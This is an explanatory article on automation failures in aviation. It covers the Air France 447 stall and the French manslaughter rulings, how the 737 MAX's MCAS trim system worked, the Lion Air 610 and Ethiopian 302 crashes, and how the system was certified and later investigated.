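The flight-control computers had a check designed to detect several blocked Pitot probes. It worked, but the pilots got no message identifying the problem. Their screen listed the consequences, including the loss of the autopilot and the change to alternate law. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have led them to think the danger was flying too fast.

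The BEA attributed the pilot's first large inputs to startle, made worse by his earlier worry about the weather and a lack of practice hand-flying at high altitude. He may also have been trying to regain the 300 feet that his altimeter falsely showed he had lost. The BEA found it much harder to explain why he kept pulling back on the stick. It considered his preoccupation with the roll, his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud, and an overload that left him no attention for flying the aircraft, but could not choose between them.

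He may then have misread the stall as excessive speed. The aircraft was shaking, the airflow was noisy, and an arrow on the speed display briefly indicated acceleration. About a minute into the stall warning he said "I have the impression we have speed", reduced thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. He may also have shared a common belief that this aircraft could not stall, which was true only in normal law.

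His colleague had trouble seeing what he was doing because the two sidesticks are not linked and, in cloud at night, there was no horizon outside. For 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, another alert was sounding because the aircraft had left its selected altitude. Research cited by the investigators suggests that people under heavy workload can fail to notice an alarm that conflicts with what they see.

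A clear message, such as "airspeed unreliable", would have been the simplest improvement. The autopilot could also, in principle, have made the handover gentler by holding a known pitch until a pilot took over, because the aircraft's inertial sensors measure pitch without the Pitot probes. The procedure for unreliable airspeed already has pilots hold a known pitch and thrust while they work out which speeds to believe. Engineers would have to ensure that the autopilot rejected the right data, which Qantas 72 had shown to be difficult.

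A machine-learned system could make it harder to tell the person taking over why the automation disengaged. The A330's automation disengaged because of a specific, understandable condition, which its designers could have displayed. A learned controller that disengages because its confidence is low may have no comparable reason to display.

### Thirteen other flights

The BEA studied thirteen earlier cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise on A330s and A340s to find out whether Flight 447's crew had behaved unusually. Investigators found no sign in the recordings or the crews' accounts that any of the earlier crews had applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, and from these and similar events the investigators concluded that nearly all crews who heard it thought it irrelevant. Yet every aircraft stayed within its limits, and apart from deliberate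 descents, altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet.

In 2003, the autopilot disconnected on another A330, operated by the Brazilian airline TAM, and both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them all the way. The nose rose to 13 degrees and the stall warning sounded several times, but each time the crew pushed the nose down firmly, and they stayed within 600 feet of their altitude.

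The comparison shows that flight 447's crew were typical in missing the procedure and distrusting the warning, but not in holding the nose up. It also shows that the manufacturer, the airline and the regulators had misjudged the risk. They knew that probes were icing up, and they were replacing some of them. They considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and no crew had strayed far from its flight path. They assumed that crews would use the procedure, and overlooked that crews were not doing so. The same assumption allows a safety assessment to treat the expected crew response as certain.

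Training had done little to prepare the pilots. Both copilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier, but in a scenario without the many messages. They had practised approaches to a stall at low altitude, where they expected the warning and knew what to do next. A decline in manual flying skill, which other research has studied, may also have contributed.

The BEA issued 41 recommendations, including some on flight recorders and the search for missing aircraft. Those on pilots covered initial and recurrent training, the relief of the captain, and more realistic simulators. Others covered cockpit displays. In its analysis, the BEA questioned whether the guidance bars should reappear automatically. It also favoured adding a visual signal to the audible stall warning, and saw a case for a warning that keeps working when airspeed measurements fail.

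### Crew or design?

Flying's *The Final Chapter* concluded from the report that almost all the events leading to the crash were associated with crew training and expectations. Airbus and Air France have blamed pilot error, but the French pilots' union SNPL calls it "unacceptable" to hold only the pilots responsible without considering the systemic failures.

There is a strong case for blaming the crew for the first minute. The aircraft would nearly have flown itself, and thirteen other crews had handled the same fault. The display design doesn't fully explain the initial pull on the stick, since the flight director bars were absent for much of it. The case for blaming the design is stronger after that. No message named the fault, the pilots couldn't see each other's inputs, and for a time the bars directed them to pitch up when they needed to pitch down. Once the measured speeds fell below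 60 knots, the stall warning stopped, and correctly lowering the nose could set it off again.

Better training might have kept the pilot from pulling back on the sidestick, and better displays might have helped the crew notice and correct the mistake. Displays have the advantage that every crew sees them, including crews that have forgotten a simulator session.

### Acquittal and conviction in France

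French prosecutors charged Air France and Airbus with involuntary manslaughter. According to *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict*, an Associated Press article published by LatestLY, Air France was accused of failing to train its crews for iced-up probes, and Airbus of doing too little to warn airlines and ensure that crews were trained. The article also cites an AP investigation, which found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002.

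In 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus, finding negligence but no certain link to the crash. Jowhar's *Air France and Airbus acquitted by French court in 2009 Rio-Paris crash* quotes the judge: "A probable causal link isn't sufficient to characterise an offence." The prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges but later appealed.

The second trial ran for eight weeks in late 2025. On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus and called them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes that the pilots' actions were part of. Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000. Both said they would appeal, Airbus to France's highest court.

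The two rulings differ mainly on causation. According to CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash*, prosecutors had to prove both that the companies were negligent and how that negligence caused the crash. The first court thought the pilots' errors left that link in doubt, while the appeal court treated those errors as part of a chain of events that the companies had started. The appeal court's view fits the BEA's evidence on earlier incidents better, but it is hard to accept that the companies were "solely" responsible. Five of the six events in the investigators' summary concern what the crew did or failed to do, and nobody has fully explained why the pilot kept pulling back on the stick.

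Investigators aim to prevent future accidents, so they can recommend changing something that only probably contributed to a crash. A criminal court must decide whether a particular defendant broke a duty and whether the deaths resulted from that breach. If it was already too late for flight 447 to recover when the stall warning first stopped, the rule that silenced it may have caused no deaths, which would matter a great deal to a court. Investigators would still want the rule changed, because another crew might hear the warning stop while they still had time to recover.

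## Boeing 737 MAX: how MCAS worked and what happened on the two flights

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly trimmed the nose down in response to a false angle-of-attack reading while the pilots flew manually. It kept acting on the false data, whereas the computers on Air France 447 handed control to the pilots when the airspeed data became unreliable. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely. On all three flights, MCAS followed rules that engineers had written by hand.

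### Why the larger engines led to MCAS

The MAX is a version of the 737 with larger engines. Early in the design, Boeing found that the engines and their housings pushed the nose up at high angles of attack, because the housings produce some lift ahead of the aircraft's balance point.

This changed how the controls felt. As a pilot pulls towards a stall, the column should become steadily harder to pull. US rules don't allow the resistance to fall so low that the pilot risks pulling too far. On the MAX, the engines would have helped raise the nose just when the column should have been getting harder to pull.

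According to the NTSB, Boeing changed the aerodynamics and also added MCAS. At a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down, so the pilot had to pull harder to raise the nose further. MCAS extended the 737's speed trim system, which already moved the stabiliser as speed changed during manual flight, so pilots were used to seeing the trim wheels beside them turn without their input.

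Boeing intended MCAS for unusual manoeuvres with the flaps up (flaps are the panels that extend from the wing for take-off and landing). The first version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing revised MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed, where slower airflow makes each degree of stabiliser movement less effective. The revision raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed but kept it close to the original at high speed. MCAS could now respond to a false reading during the climb after take-off by moving the stabiliser about four times as far as the first version could.

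### The rule, step by step

The main account of the Lion Air flights is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. It describes MCAS as Boeing first delivered it:

1. MCAS became active when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully up and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with speed.
2. It moved the stabiliser nose-down by an amount calculated from the angle of attack and the speed, up to the limit of 2.5 degrees. On the Lion Air flight, the stabiliser moved at about a quarter of a degree per second, so a full command would take about ten seconds.
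3. Once the angle of attack fell below a second threshold, MCAS returned the stabiliser to its original position.
4. If a pilot pressed the electric trim switch on the control wheel, the nose-down movement stopped, and the pilot could reverse it.
5. MCAS reset after a delay of five seconds. If the measured angle was still too high, it issued another command, starting from wherever the stabiliser was by then.

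The last step assumed that the pilot would hold the switch until the aircraft was fully back in trim, so that each new command would start from the same place. But MCAS did not add up its earlier commands, so the limit of 2.5 degrees applied to each command separately, not to the total.

If the angle of attack was really high, lowering the nose would reduce it and end the cycle of MCAS activations. On Lion Air 610, the left sensor's reading was about 21 degrees too high, so lowering the nose was not enough to end the cycle. At one point in a descent, the right vane measured minus 3 degrees while the left still showed 18.

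The aircraft had a vane on each side of the nose and two flight-control computers. Only one computer ran MCAS on each flight, and it read only the vane on its own side. The computers alternated between flights, starting with the left one after each power-up. A faulty left vane would therefore have no effect on MCAS during one flight, but could cause it to move the stabiliser on the next.

On other 737s, pulling back on the column cuts off nose-down trim. This cutoff might have let pilots stop MCAS by instinct, but MCAS was supposed to trim nose-down while the pilot pulled, so Boeing had to disable the cutoff whenever MCAS was active. A pilot could then be using the elevators against a stabiliser that was moving the other way, as at Nagoya in 1994.

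### How the commands add up

The trim indicator on the MAX runs from 0, which is full nose-down, to about 17, with one unit for each degree of stabiliser movement. Suppose an aircraft is in trim at 5.5 units, each MCAS command is the full 2.5, and the pilot answers each one with a short press that restores only 0.5:

| Event | Trim position afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | 5.5 |
| First MCAS command | 3.0 |
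| Pilot trims up | 3.5 |
| Second MCAS command | 1.0 |
| Pilot trims up | 1.5 |
| Third MCAS command | 0 (full nose-down) |

At the rates recorded on Lion Air 610, this would take about 40 seconds. Suppose the trim starts at *s*, each MCAS command removes *c*, and each pilot input restores *r*. After *n* commands, the trim is at *s* − *nc* + (*n* − 1)*r*, until the stabiliser reaches its stop. The pilot can keep countering the commands indefinitely if *r* equals *c*, but if *r* is smaller, the stabiliser eventually reaches full nose-down.

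Reversing a full MCAS command took the pilot longer than MCAS took to make it, because with the flaps up the pilot's switch moved the stabiliser more slowly. At one point on Lion Air 610, eight seconds of nose-up trim restored 1.6 units. At that rate, reversing a full command of 2.5 units would take more than twelve seconds, so it was better to interrupt a command early.

Pressing the trim switch briefly could also be worse than not pressing it at all. While the angle-of-attack reading stayed high, MCAS reset only after the pilot used the switch, so a pilot who never touched it would have faced a single nose-down command. A brief press recovered a little trim but allowed MCAS to issue another command of up to 2.5 degrees.

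### The miscalibrated sensor

Lion Air's engineers replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor the day before the crash, after speed and altitude had repeatedly disappeared from the captain's display. Later tests found an intermittent break in the old sensor's wiring. The aircraft's computers could detect that fault and reject the data, but they could not detect the replacement's error because the new sensor sent a normal electrical signal with the wrong angle.

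Each sensor contains two resolvers, separate electrical devices that measure the position of the same vane. One feeds the stall-warning computer and the other feeds the unit that supplies data to MCAS. This protects against a fault in one resolver but not against a mistake in calibrating both.

Xtra Aerospace, a company in Florida, had repaired the replacement sensor in 2017. To calibrate the sensor, a technician locks its vane at zero and turns each resolver until a measuring instrument shows 45 degrees. Xtra's instrument had a "relative" setting that subtracted a fixed amount from every reading. In a demonstration, investigators switched to this setting when the instrument read 25 degrees, which reset the display to 0. They then turned each resolver until the display showed 45, when its true angle was 70. Both resolvers were off by 25 degrees, but the sensor passed every later test on the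 same instrument.

KNKT considers this a possible explanation for the error. Searchers found no fragment of the sensor in the wreckage, so nobody could examine it.

A final check could have caught the error when the sensor was installed in Denpasar, on Bali. The engineer lacked the recommended test equipment and used an approved alternative, which involves moving the vane to three positions and reading the angle from a computer. He did not record the readings, and the photographs he later gave investigators showed the computer on another aircraft. When Boeing and the NTSB tried the same method on a sensor with a deliberate error of about 33 degrees, the computer showed minus 31.9 degrees in a position where the limit was plus or minus 5. The method should therefore have revealed the 21-degree error if the engineer had carried it out correctly.

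### The crew that landed safely

That evening the aircraft left Denpasar for Jakarta as Lion Air flight 043. The captain's stick shaker started at take-off and continued for the whole flight, about 96 minutes. The speed and altitude on his display disagreed with those on the first officer's. The captain knew about the new sensor and compared both displays with the standby instruments. He concluded that his display was wrong and gave control to the first officer.

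After the crew raised the flaps, the aircraft began to trim itself nose-down. The captain had looked down to get the handbook when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned him that they were diving. After three automatic trim movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back.

The captain decided that this was a runaway stabiliser, a fault in which the trim moves without a command from the pilots. He followed the procedure from memory and used the cutout switches, which disconnect power from the trim motor. A few minutes later he switched the power back on, and the nose-down trim returned almost immediately, so he cut the power again. For the rest of the flight, the crew turned the trim wheels by hand.

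In the technical log, the captain reported that the speed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light had come on for the system that simulates resistance in the control column. He didn't mention the stick shaker or the runaway trim, and the cutout switches were back in their normal position after landing. Engineers in Jakarta flushed the airspeed and altitude sensing system and cleaned an electrical connector, then released the aircraft. In a separate safety report, the captain wrote that the speed trim system was "running to the wrong direction". The airline's safety department acknowledged that report at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after flight 610 crashed.

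A warning that the two vanes disagreed might have prevented this. Boeing intended every MAX to display this warning when the vanes' readings differed by at least 10 degrees for ten seconds. By mistake, the software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not bought. KNKT thought that the captain would probably have reported the warning, and that the matching maintenance task would have led engineers to check the readings.

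### Lion Air 610: twenty-six commands

Flight 610 took off at 6:20 the next morning (23:20 UTC). The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and messages soon showed that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. The first officer asked the controller for their altitude. The controller gave him the figure on the radar display, but it almost certainly came from the aircraft's own instruments, so it was not an independent check.

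At 23:22:33 the flaps fully retracted and MCAS began trimming the nose down. In about ten seconds it moved the trim from 6.1 to 3.8 units, and the aircraft lost about 600 feet. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again, which stopped MCAS, although there is no sign that he knew it would. Less than three minutes later the flaps were retracted again, without any recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed its nose-down commands as soon as they were fully up.

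The captain countered 21 MCAS commands over the next five minutes, about one every fifteen seconds. He usually brought the trim back above 5 units and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. He was successfully using one of the available overrides, but he had to keep repeating it while flying with an active stick shaker and following the controller's instructions.

The captain called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure about a minute after take-off, but the first officer, who was trying to diagnose the problem, took more than three and a half minutes to find the checklist. One step required the crew to compare the speed displays once the aircraft was in trim and stable, but MCAS kept it from reaching that state. A speed also counted as unreliable only if it differed by more than 20 knots from a value in a table, and the two pilots' displays were about 15 knots apart.

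At 23:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take control "for a while". The recording contains no explanation from him of the trim inputs he had been making. The first officer trimmed up for three seconds and accepted control at 23:30:54, when the trim was at about 5.4 units. KNKT's data show what happened next:

| Time (UTC) | MCAS trims down for | Trim position reached | First officer trims up for | His pull on the column |
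|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 | 1 second | Not given |
| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 2.9 | 5 seconds in all | 29 kg |
| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 | 2 seconds | 37 kg |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 | 2 seconds | 42 kg |
| 23:31:53 | Until the recording ended | Near 0 | None recorded | Not given |

The first officer applied nose-up trim for ten seconds in total, compared with 23 seconds of nose-down trim from MCAS before its last command. At 23:31:33 he told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was arranging an altitude with the controller, replied that it was OK. Thirteen seconds later the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. The recorder stopped at 23:31:54.

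KNKT concluded that the captain's training or experience had enabled him to recognise the need for sustained trim, while the first officer's had not. The first officer's training records included comments on his difficulty in handling the aircraft, which explains some of the difference, but he had also spent the previous five minutes reading a checklist for a different problem. The captain had countered so many MCAS commands that the aircraft may have seemed more manageable than it was. Without a warning about the trim, the first officer had one minute to work out what the captain had been doing.

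### Ethiopian 302: cutout came after the trim had built up

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA required airlines to tell crews how to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure if a false angle-of-attack reading caused nose-down trim. The crew of Ethiopian 302 used the cutout switches after only two MCAS commands.

According to the state news agency ENA (2022), Ethiopia's transport minister said the left angle-of-attack sensor failed immediately after take-off. The flight recorder registered 74.5 degrees from the left sensor and 15.3 from the right. The captain's stick shaker started, and his speed and altitude readings fell below the first officer's.

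MCAS activated once the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. The NTSB, working from the Ethiopian preliminary report, gives this sequence:

1. MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds. About three seconds later, the captain trimmed up but restored only part of the movement.
2. Five seconds after his input, MCAS trimmed down again. This time he restored the full movement, but the uncorrected part of the first command remained.
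3. The crew discussed the cutout switches and then apparently used them. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level.
4. About 32 seconds before impact, two very short nose-up trim inputs moved the stabiliser. The trim motor therefore had power again.
5. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed nose-down once more, and the aircraft began its final dive.

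The recorder registered four automatic commands but only three stabiliser movements, according to KNKT's summary of the preliminary findings. One command had no effect because the cutout switches had cut power to the motor. The switches also disabled the pilots' electric trim, which was the quickest way to remove the nose-down trim that had already built up.

The pilots could then move the stabiliser only with the trim wheel, which turns it through cables. KNKT's summary states only that manual trim "was not working". The wheel probably required too much force. When the stabiliser pushes the nose down and the pilots pull the elevators up, the airflow loads the mechanism the wheel turns. This load grows with the square of the speed, so it is about 85% greater at 340 knots than at 250 for the same control positions. Flight 302's engines remained near take-off thrust, and the aircraft accelerated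 past its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. Releasing the column for a moment would have reduced the load, but it would also have let the nose drop when the aircraft had little height to lose.

The crew probably restored power because they could not turn the manual trim wheel. If so, a long press on the electric trim switch was their best chance, but they made two short inputs that recovered very little trim and were enough to reset MCAS. These inputs are hard to explain from the flight data alone, although the pilots were still holding a heavy column and had just found that manual trim would not work.

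The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's final report, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), attributes the crash to repeated MCAS commands caused by false angle-of-attack data. The NTSB and the French BEA published separate comments on the report, and the NTSB (2023) thought it gave too little attention to the crew's performance.

### What it took to override MCAS

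Pilots could oppose or stop MCAS in several ways, and each had a drawback:

| Pilot's action | Effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the column | Elevators oppose the stabiliser | MCAS continues, and the force needed increases |
| Press the trim switch | Stops and reverses the movement | MCAS can start again five seconds later |
| Use the cutout switches | Stops all powered trim | The pilots lose their electric trim too |
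| Extend the flaps | Makes MCAS inactive | The flaps have a speed limit, and the crews had no procedure for using them this way |

The cutout switches were the intended remedy, but the crew first had to recognise a trim problem. A false angle of attack set off the stick shaker and made the speed and altitude displays disagree. This pointed the Lion Air 610 crew towards the unreliable-airspeed checklist rather than the runaway-stabiliser procedure, which would have stopped MCAS. Pilots might also expect a runaway motor to keep going, but the stabiliser stopped when the pilot trimmed and started moving again several seconds later. Even the captain of flight 043, who used the right procedure, later described the problem as a fault in the speed trim system. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that crews would readily recognise the trim movement and respond correctly, but Boeing had not tested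 them with all these alarms at once.

Timing mattered as much as diagnosis. If the aircraft was near its proper trim, a pilot could cut power to the electric trim and make small adjustments by hand, as the crew of flight 043 did for most of the way to Jakarta. If the stabiliser was well nose-down, the pilot needed to restore the trim electrically before cutting the power. A crew that cut the power first, as the Ethiopian crew did, would stop MCAS but might be unable to reverse the nose-down trim it had already applied.

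Pulling back on the control column gave the pilots less protection than it seemed to. The first officer of Lion Air 610 eventually pulled with 103 pounds of force (about 47 kg), and the aircraft still descended. In certification tests for normal controllability, US and Indonesian rules allow at most 75 pounds for a short two-handed pull and 10 pounds for a sustained pull.

Investigators recreated the Lion Air conditions in Boeing's engineering simulator. The aircraft remained controllable as long as the pilots countered each MCAS command with enough electric trim, and the runaway-stabiliser procedure solved the problem. But when the pilots used only short trim inputs, they could not hold altitude by pulling on the column. After two full MCAS commands without nose-up trim, one participant described the column as "too heavy".

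One crew used the override successfully, but that crew had a third pilot watching and a captain who already knew about the new sensor. Other crews would find it hard to count on either in an emergency that could begin within minutes of take-off.

### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months after the second crash, according to Flightradar24. In a 2019 statement, before regulators had certified the new software, Boeing described three changes to MCAS:

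- It would activate only if both angle-of-attack sensors agreed.
- It would activate only once in response to a false angle of attack.
- The pilot would always be able to counter its maximum command with the control column.

The first change alone would probably have prevented both crashes. The sensors differed by about 21 degrees on Lion Air 610 and 59 degrees on Ethiopian 302, which any sensible comparison would detect. MCAS stays off when the sensors disagree. The control column then has less of the intended resistance near a stall, but a crew flying normally should not notice.

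The other two changes matter if both sensors are wrong in the same way, for example because of ice or the same calibration mistake. Suppose they agree on a false high angle when the trim is at 5.5 units. The old MCAS could keep moving the stabiliser towards zero after each short trim input. If it could activate only once, with the old limit of 2.5 degrees, the stabiliser would stop at 3.0 units. The third change keeps the limit low enough for the pilot to hold the nose up without trimming.

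Boeing said the changes would prevent the flight-control conditions of the Lion Air accident from ever recurring. Boeing had an interest in saying so, but the claim is credible for a single false sensor reading, because the redesign no longer depends on the crew diagnosing the problem correctly in time. The same limits could be placed on a machine-learned controller. Engineers could compare its sensors and restrict how far it moves the stabiliser without understanding its internal workings, though they would still have to know how much movement a pilot could counter.

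Even with the redesign, the false angle-of-attack reading would still have set off the stick shaker on all three flights and made the speed and altitude displays disagree. But the pilots could have dealt with those alarms in an aircraft that stayed in trim. In the simulator, crews who left the flaps extended, which kept MCAS inactive, worked through the same alarms and returned to land without significant difficulty.

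## Boeing 737 MAX: how MCAS was approved and how investigators explained the crashes

The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and limits repeated trim commands. Boeing could have included both protections from the start, since neither needed new technology, but the FAA certified the MAX without them in March 2017. Because Boeing had judged that pilots would quickly correct a false MCAS command, the rules allowed a design in which a single sensor could trigger one. Investigators broadly agree on this but disagree about how much the crews' flying contributed to the crashes. That disagreement also affects what people who build other automated systems can learn from the case.

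### From two conditions to one

Boeing first designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. The New York Times reported in 2019 that this version acted only when it received signals of both a high angle of attack and a high acceleration, such as a tight turn produces. A faulty angle-of-attack vane alone would not have triggered it in ordinary flight. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, it dropped the acceleration condition, because an aircraft can slowly approach a stall without such acceleration. This removed a check on the angle-of-attack sensor at the same time as Boeing was allowing each MCAS command to move the stabiliser further.

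According to the NTSB, pilots tried the revised version of MCAS in a motion simulator, and Boeing left the hazard classification unchanged. The classification depended more on how Boeing expected pilots to respond than on how far the stabiliser moved.

### Why Boeing rated the failure as "major"

Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser to its full limit without cause in normal flight. It rated this failure as major, meaning it could be allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots would readily recognise the movement from the trim wheel, the flight path or the force on the column, and could return to level flight with the column alone or with trim. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to treat it as a runaway stabiliser.

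The FAA's flight-test guide supported this reasoning. It assumes that a pilot will immediately trim away a heavy control force, so that such forces never last long. Boeing made the same assumptions for the flight controls on all its models.

In its September 2020 report on the MAX, the House of Representatives' transportation committee found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within about four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. At the rate recorded on Lion Air 610, MCAS would move the stabiliser about one degree in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in ten.

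The rating also required crews to be extremely reliable. If false MCAS commands occurred as often as the major class allows, crews could fail to recover at most once in 10,000 encounters without the resulting crashes exceeding the limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours. In service, three crews encountered the fault and two crashed. Three encounters are too few to establish a rate, but if the true failure rate were one in 10,000, the chance of two or more crashes in three encounters would be about three in 100 million.

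### The alarms that the simulator left out

To test its assumptions, Boeing had engineers move the simulator's stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate a false angle of attack because, it told the NTSB, it wanted to examine the response to an MCAS command regardless of the cause.

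There is some logic in this, since a nose-down stabiliser is equally dangerous whatever moved it. But the cause determined what else went wrong in the cockpit. A false angle of attack also set off the stick shaker and made the speed and altitude displays disagree. Neither the simulator tests nor the written safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed covered these effects. The flights went quite differently from the tests:

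| Boeing's assumption | What the crews did |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise unwanted trim | Lion Air 043's captain recognised it after three movements, with help from a third pilot. Lion Air 610's crew worked on the airspeed checklist instead |
| Pilots trim away the column force at once | Lion Air 610's captain did so repeatedly, but his first officer trimmed too little. Ethiopian 302's captain only partly reversed the first command |
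| The column alone can restore level flight | Lion Air 610 kept descending while the first officer pulled with 103 pounds of force |
| Pilots follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure | Lion Air 043's crew did. Ethiopian 302's crew used the cutout switches while the aircraft was still out of trim |

Boeing's mistakes reinforced each other. Its expectation that pilots would respond quickly justified the major rating, which in turn justified using a single sensor. Relying on one sensor made a false command more likely, and when that sensor failed, it also set off the alarms that made a quick response less likely.

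### Why pilots did not know about MCAS

Boeing wanted regulators to treat the MAX as a variant of the older 737, so that pilots could move to it without simulator training. In its contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing agreed to a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required such training, according to the House committee. The committee also found minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, which included a warning that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training.

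In March 2016, Boeing decided to extend MCAS to operate at low speed as well. That month, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, arguing that it operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed, but its officials responsible for training did not know about the extension. In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving those officials. A judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the department's request, after Boeing had agreed to pay or invest about $1.1 billion.

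It is unclear how much describing MCAS in the manual would have helped. The captain of Lion Air 043 knew nothing about MCAS but still stopped it, because he recognised the trim movement. The Ethiopian crew crashed four months after Boeing had told airlines about MCAS. The omission probably mattered most on Lion Air 610, where the captain held off MCAS for several minutes, apparently without understanding what he was countering. If he had known that a single system was lowering the nose every time he released the trim switch, he could have told his first officer or cut power to the trim motor.

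### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

US law allows the FAA to authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. This is reasonable because Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than any regulator could, and the FAA could not hire enough people to repeat their work. At the time of the MAX, about 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees in this role.

The University of York's *Accidental autonomy* (2019) quotes Mary Schiavo, a former inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, who thought that the FAA only pretended to inspect and that Boeing did nearly all the work itself. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, was more measured. It found in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had not presented MCAS as one complete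 function, and its documents had gone to separate groups, so few people could see how the changes fitted together. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

The House committee was harsher, blaming technical assumptions, commercial pressure, concealment by Boeing and "grossly insufficient" oversight by the FAA. The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, so it may reflect some political bias, but much of it is based on Boeing's own documents.

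The missing warning about disagreeing vanes is a simpler example of the limits of this oversight. According to KNKT, the Indonesian investigators, the warning was part of the certified design, but a subcontractor's software left it out on some aircraft, and neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed before the MAX entered service. When Boeing found out, it decided the missing warning was not a safety matter and scheduled the correction for the next display software update, which had not yet happened when Lion Air 610 crashed.

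### Seven recommendations and a new law

The NTSB published its findings on the safety assessment in September 2019, before either country had finished its investigation. It was concerned that the FAA was still using the same process to approve other aircraft. The NTSB recommended that the FAA:

1. require Boeing to reconsider its MAX safety assessments, taking account of every alarm that might accompany a failure, and to change the design, procedures or training where needed
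2. require the same for all other airliners with US approval
3. notify foreign regulators and encourage them to examine their own processes
4. develop methods for testing assumptions about how pilots respond to failures
5. write those methods into its rules and guidance
6. develop standards for diagnostic systems that show pilots which action comes first
7. require such systems on airliners

The NTSB compared the two crashes with Air France 447, where the cockpit messages had listed the effects of the iced probes but not the fault itself. French investigators had suggested a dedicated warning in 2012. In 2018 and 2019, the 737 MAX crews again had to work out from several alarms that a single sensor was faulty.

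Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said the report did not analyse the pilots' actions and left that to Indonesia and Ethiopia, according to the NTSB's announcement (2019). So although the report shows that Boeing's assumptions were wrong, it doesn't establish whether a competent crew should have coped.

Congress acted on some of these findings in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA approves each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and the law forbids managers to interfere with their work. The law also required a modern crew-alerting system on new airliners certified after December 2022. Congress later exempted two more MAX models from this requirement, on condition that Boeing add other safety features.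 The exemption kept the alerts consistent across the MAX family, but it also postponed the improvement that the NTSB had requested because of the MAX.

### Nine factors in Indonesia

KNKT published its final report on Lion Air 610 on 25 October 2019. It listed nine contributing factors, without ranking them:

1. Boeing's assumptions about the crew's response followed industry guidance but proved wrong.
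2. On the strength of those assumptions and an incomplete review of the alarms, Boeing and the FAA accepted that a single sensor met the requirements.
3. MCAS depended on that one sensor.
4. The manuals and training gave no guidance on MCAS.
5. The warning that the vanes disagreed was missing.
6. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor and had not noticed.
7. The engineer in Denpasar may not have tested the sensor properly when he installed it.
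8. The previous crew did not record the stick shaker or the runaway trim in the log.
9. The crew could not manage the alarms, the repeated MCAS commands and the radio calls, partly because of weaknesses that their instructors had already noted.

Newspapers and trade publications quickly ranked the contributing factors, which the report had not done. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, called Boeing the catalyst for the disaster. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) put the design in its headline but began its summary with the sensor and "poorly trained pilots". World of Aviation reproduced an account that called the contributing factors "probable causes". The FAA revoked the certificate of the repair shop, Xtra Aerospace, the day the report was released, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

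The first five factors concern the design and its approval, and the evidence supports that emphasis. They also matter most for preventing another crash. Sensors will sometimes be wrong and crews will sometimes leave things out of the log, but neither would have led to repeated nose-down commands in an aircraft that compared its two vanes. Sumwalt (2019), in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, told the Senate that KNKT had repeated the NTSB's seven recommendations and added 25 of its own, addressed to seven organisations including the airline.

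### Ethiopia against the United States and France

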